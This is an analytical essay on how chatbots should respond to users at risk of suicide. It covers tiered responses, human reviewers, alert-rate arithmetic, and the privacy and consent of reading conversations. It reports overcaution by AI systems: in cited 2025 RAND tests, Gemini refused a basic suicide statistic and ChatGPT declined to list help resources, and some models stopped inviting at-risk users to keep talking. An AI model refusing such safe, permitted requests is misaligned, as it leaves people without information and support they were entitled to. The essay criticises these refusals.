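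Other developers do less after the first message. *AI and Suicide Prevention* (Saltz and Leibowicz, 2026) compared the main companies in early 2026. Anthropic used a classifier to trigger a crisis banner in Claude, and Google's Gemini redirected high-risk users to crisis resources without continuing the conversation. Saltz and Leibowicz knew of no company that reported self-harm to the police or connected a user directly to a human helper.

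### Keeping support apart from contact

A message of support needs no reviewer, because if it is mistaken, the user just reads two unnecessary lines. An alert to a relative can expose a secret, start a family crisis or put the user in danger, so it needs much stronger evidence. In this design, the system makes every first decision before the chatbot's next reply.

| Situation | What the chatbot does at once | Reviewer and deadline | If nobody answers | Remedy for a mistake |
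|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any sign of distress, even a doubtful one | Ask how the user is, offer a crisis line and keep talking (A) | None (J) | Support continues | The user closes the message, and no penalty follows (J) |
| Serious concern, and the user has named a contact | The same, and tell the user that the contact may hear (J) | Trained reviewer, one hour, or 15 minutes if danger seems close (J) | A supervisor takes the case; no unreviewed notice unless the user chose that in advance (J) | Tell the user and the contact that the alert was wrong |
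| Serious concern, and no contact | The same, and offer to help the user reach someone (J) | None (J) | Support continues | As in the first row |
| A teenager with a linked parent | The same, and ask whether home is safe (J) | Two trained reviewers, one hour (J) | A supervisor takes the case; no automatic notice (J) | Explain the mistake to both, though the parent cannot forget it |
| An attempt seems to be under way | Urge the user to call emergency services, and stay in the conversation (J) | Two reviewers on duty, two minutes (J) | The case passes to other staff until someone takes it (J) | Call emergency services back at once |

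Hardly anything in this table comes from sport. Officiating supports the general idea of a reversible first step, but no referee has to make a decision like whether to tell a parent that their child may be suicidal.

The evidence about chatbots most strongly supports keeping the conversation open. Saltz and Leibowicz argue that ending it can amount to abandoning someone in a crisis. They describe a study by Santos and colleagues in which few of the six models consistently gave practical support or invited the user to keep talking. Judd and colleagues found that an open-source model became less likely to invite further conversation as users showed more signs of risk.

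The program should also judge the whole conversation. Reviewers from Common Sense Media, a child-safety organisation, found that chatbots handled explicit statements better than warning signs that built up gradually. When OpenAI gave an earlier default model, GPT-5.5 Instant, summaries of safety concerns from previous conversations, the model's rate of safe responses in suicide and self-harm cases improved by 39%.

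When a question is safe to answer, the system should answer it and offer support as well. In tests that the RAND Corporation published in 2025, Gemini would not give the number of people who die by suicide in the United States each year, and ChatGPT declined to list online resources for someone with suicidal thoughts. Denying a student a statistic does less harm than turning away a person who asks for help.

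The last row goes further than the practice Saltz and Leibowicz found, and is the most debatable choice. People who had experienced such interventions told them that forced rescue can be harmful, especially for minorities who face a higher risk of police violence, and that some people avoid helplines for fear of being hospitalized against their will. The row therefore covers only an attempt that seems to be happening now. Reviewers also need the user's location, which many chatbot operators don't have. An operator that lacks either staff or users' locations should leave this row out and tell users that nobody will send help.

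### A million conversations

The cost of human review depends on how rare the danger is. In a hypothetical example, a chatbot has one million conversations, and the user is at risk in 1,000 of them (0.1%). The program detects 90% of those and raises false alarms in 1% of the rest.

- True alerts: 1,000 × 90% = 900, which leaves 100 people undetected.
- False alerts: 999,000 × 1% = 9,990.
- Share of alerts that are right: 900 ÷ 10,890, or about 8%.
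- Review time at five minutes each: 10,890 × 5 ÷ 60, or about 908 hours.

If the million conversations arrived evenly over one day, about 38 reviewers would have to be reading at all times, with no one extra to cover a busy evening.

Support messages can use a lower threshold. Using the same figures, suppose a more sensitive setting detects 98% of people at risk but raises false alarms in 5% of other conversations. The chatbot would reach 80 more people and show 39,960 more unneeded messages, or about 500 for each extra person reached. That seems acceptable when the message is two lines with a helpline number, but 500 mistaken calls to relatives for each extra person reached would be intolerable.

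A second automated screen could check the 10,890 alerts before a person reads any. The table compares two hypothetical screens. The first, whose mistakes are unrelated to the original program's, passes on 90% of true alerts and 10% of false ones. The second resembles the original program, so it agrees with that program more often, passing on 95% of true alerts and 50% of false ones.

| | No second screen | Screen with unrelated errors | Screen with similar errors |
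|---|---|---|---|
| True alerts that reach a reviewer | 900 | 810 | 855 |
| False alerts that reach a reviewer | 9,990 | 999 | 4,995 |
| Share of alerts that are right | 8% | 45% | 15% |
| Reviewer hours | 908 | 151 | 488 |
| People at risk whom no reviewer sees | 100 | 190 | 145 |

The better screen saves 757 hours of work, but it also keeps reviewers from seeing another 90 people. That is a little over eight hours saved for each additional person missed. If a reviewer's answer could bring those people help, the time saved doesn't justify missing them.

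The 90 would disproportionately be people who hint that they are a burden to others, write in a second language, or disguise the question. Saltz and Leibowicz mention a writer who, while actively suicidal, told a chatbot that he was a student asking for research.

The screen is more useful for ordering the review queue. Reviewers can start with the 1,809 alerts that pass it, which takes 151 hours, and read the other 9,081 when they have time. The screen should not affect who gets support. All 900 people whom the first program detected would still see the crisis line and still have a person or an AI system to talk to.

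Reviewers' mistakes matter more when the reviewers can contact a third party. Suppose they confirm 80% of the true alerts and mistakenly confirm 5% of the false ones. Without a second review, they would approve 720 justified notices and about 500 mistaken ones. If a second reviewer with the same error rates had to agree, and the two reviewers' mistakes were unrelated, 576 justified notices and 25 mistaken ones would go out. The second review would take about 100 more hours and would block 144 justified notices.

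The design requires one reviewer when the user chose the contact in advance, because the contact knows what the notice means and the user has accepted some risk of a false alarm. It requires two before alerting a parent, because the parent may be the cause of the teenager's distress.

Even a correct alert cannot predict whether someone will die by suicide. Robert Litman, who co-founded the first suicide prevention centre, estimated that three or four in a hundred people at high risk die by suicide over the next couple of years. If that held for the 900 true alerts, 27 to 36 of those people would die by suicide, and no reviewer could tell which. A notice to a contact should therefore ask for a conversation without predicting what the person will do.

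### Who may read the conversation

In this example, human reviewers would read private messages from 9,990 people who were not at risk to find 900 who were. Many people tell a chatbot things because no person is listening. If they learn that someone may read their messages, those most afraid of exposure may stop writing about suicide, and the program would then have no messages from them to detect. heise online's *OpenAI reads ChatGPT in case of doubt with* also raises the question of whether OpenAI scans every conversation, which would be an intrusion even if no human saw the result.

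OpenAI replies that reviewers have limited access, work in secure systems and must keep what they read confidential. These rules reduce leaks and misuse, but they do not resolve the objection to a stranger reading the conversation at all.

A second reply compares reviewers with clinicians, who may break confidentiality when a patient is in imminent danger. But clinicians have a professional duty of care, and the law limits when they may act. Saltz and Leibowicz note that in the United States, users of general chatbots lack protections equivalent to those for medical records.

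Consent is a better answer, because someone who names a trusted contact has asked for a person to step in, and human review protects them from a mistaken alert. But the feature is optional, and NPR reports that someone already in crisis may find it hard to set up. A chatbot could reach more people by offering the choice to every new user at a calm moment. The contact deserves privacy too, since OpenAI may receive their name and phone number from the user before the contact has agreed to anything.

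The design therefore has people read a conversation only when their answer could change what happens. If the user has no contact or linked parent and no attempt seems to be under way, a reviewer could do nothing that the chatbot has not already done, so the objection succeeds. If one user in ten had named a contact, and those users were flagged as often as everyone else, this rule would also cut the number of conversations reviewers read from 10,890 to about 1,090 and the time they need from 908 hours to 91, not counting linked teenagers and emergencies.

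Consent is harder to get for voice chat, because a recording includes at least two people and one cannot consent for the other. Roblox requires everyone who uses voice chat to be recorded. It lets only its safety teams access the recordings, although it may share anonymised copies with contractors. A platform that children use has a fair case for requiring recording, as long as it tells them before they first speak and deletes harmless recordings quickly.

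Auditing the chatbot for misses raises the objection again. Among the 989,110 conversations that the program left alone, 100 involve someone at risk, so a reviewer reading at random would have to read about 9,900 conversations, which would take more than 800 hours, to find one. Few users would accept having so many conversations read. The operator can instead ask for volunteers, and test the program on conversations written by clinicians and people who have been suicidal, including some that express the risk indirectly or disguise it. Staff can use the same scripts for the hand-off tests before launch, playing the user and the contact.
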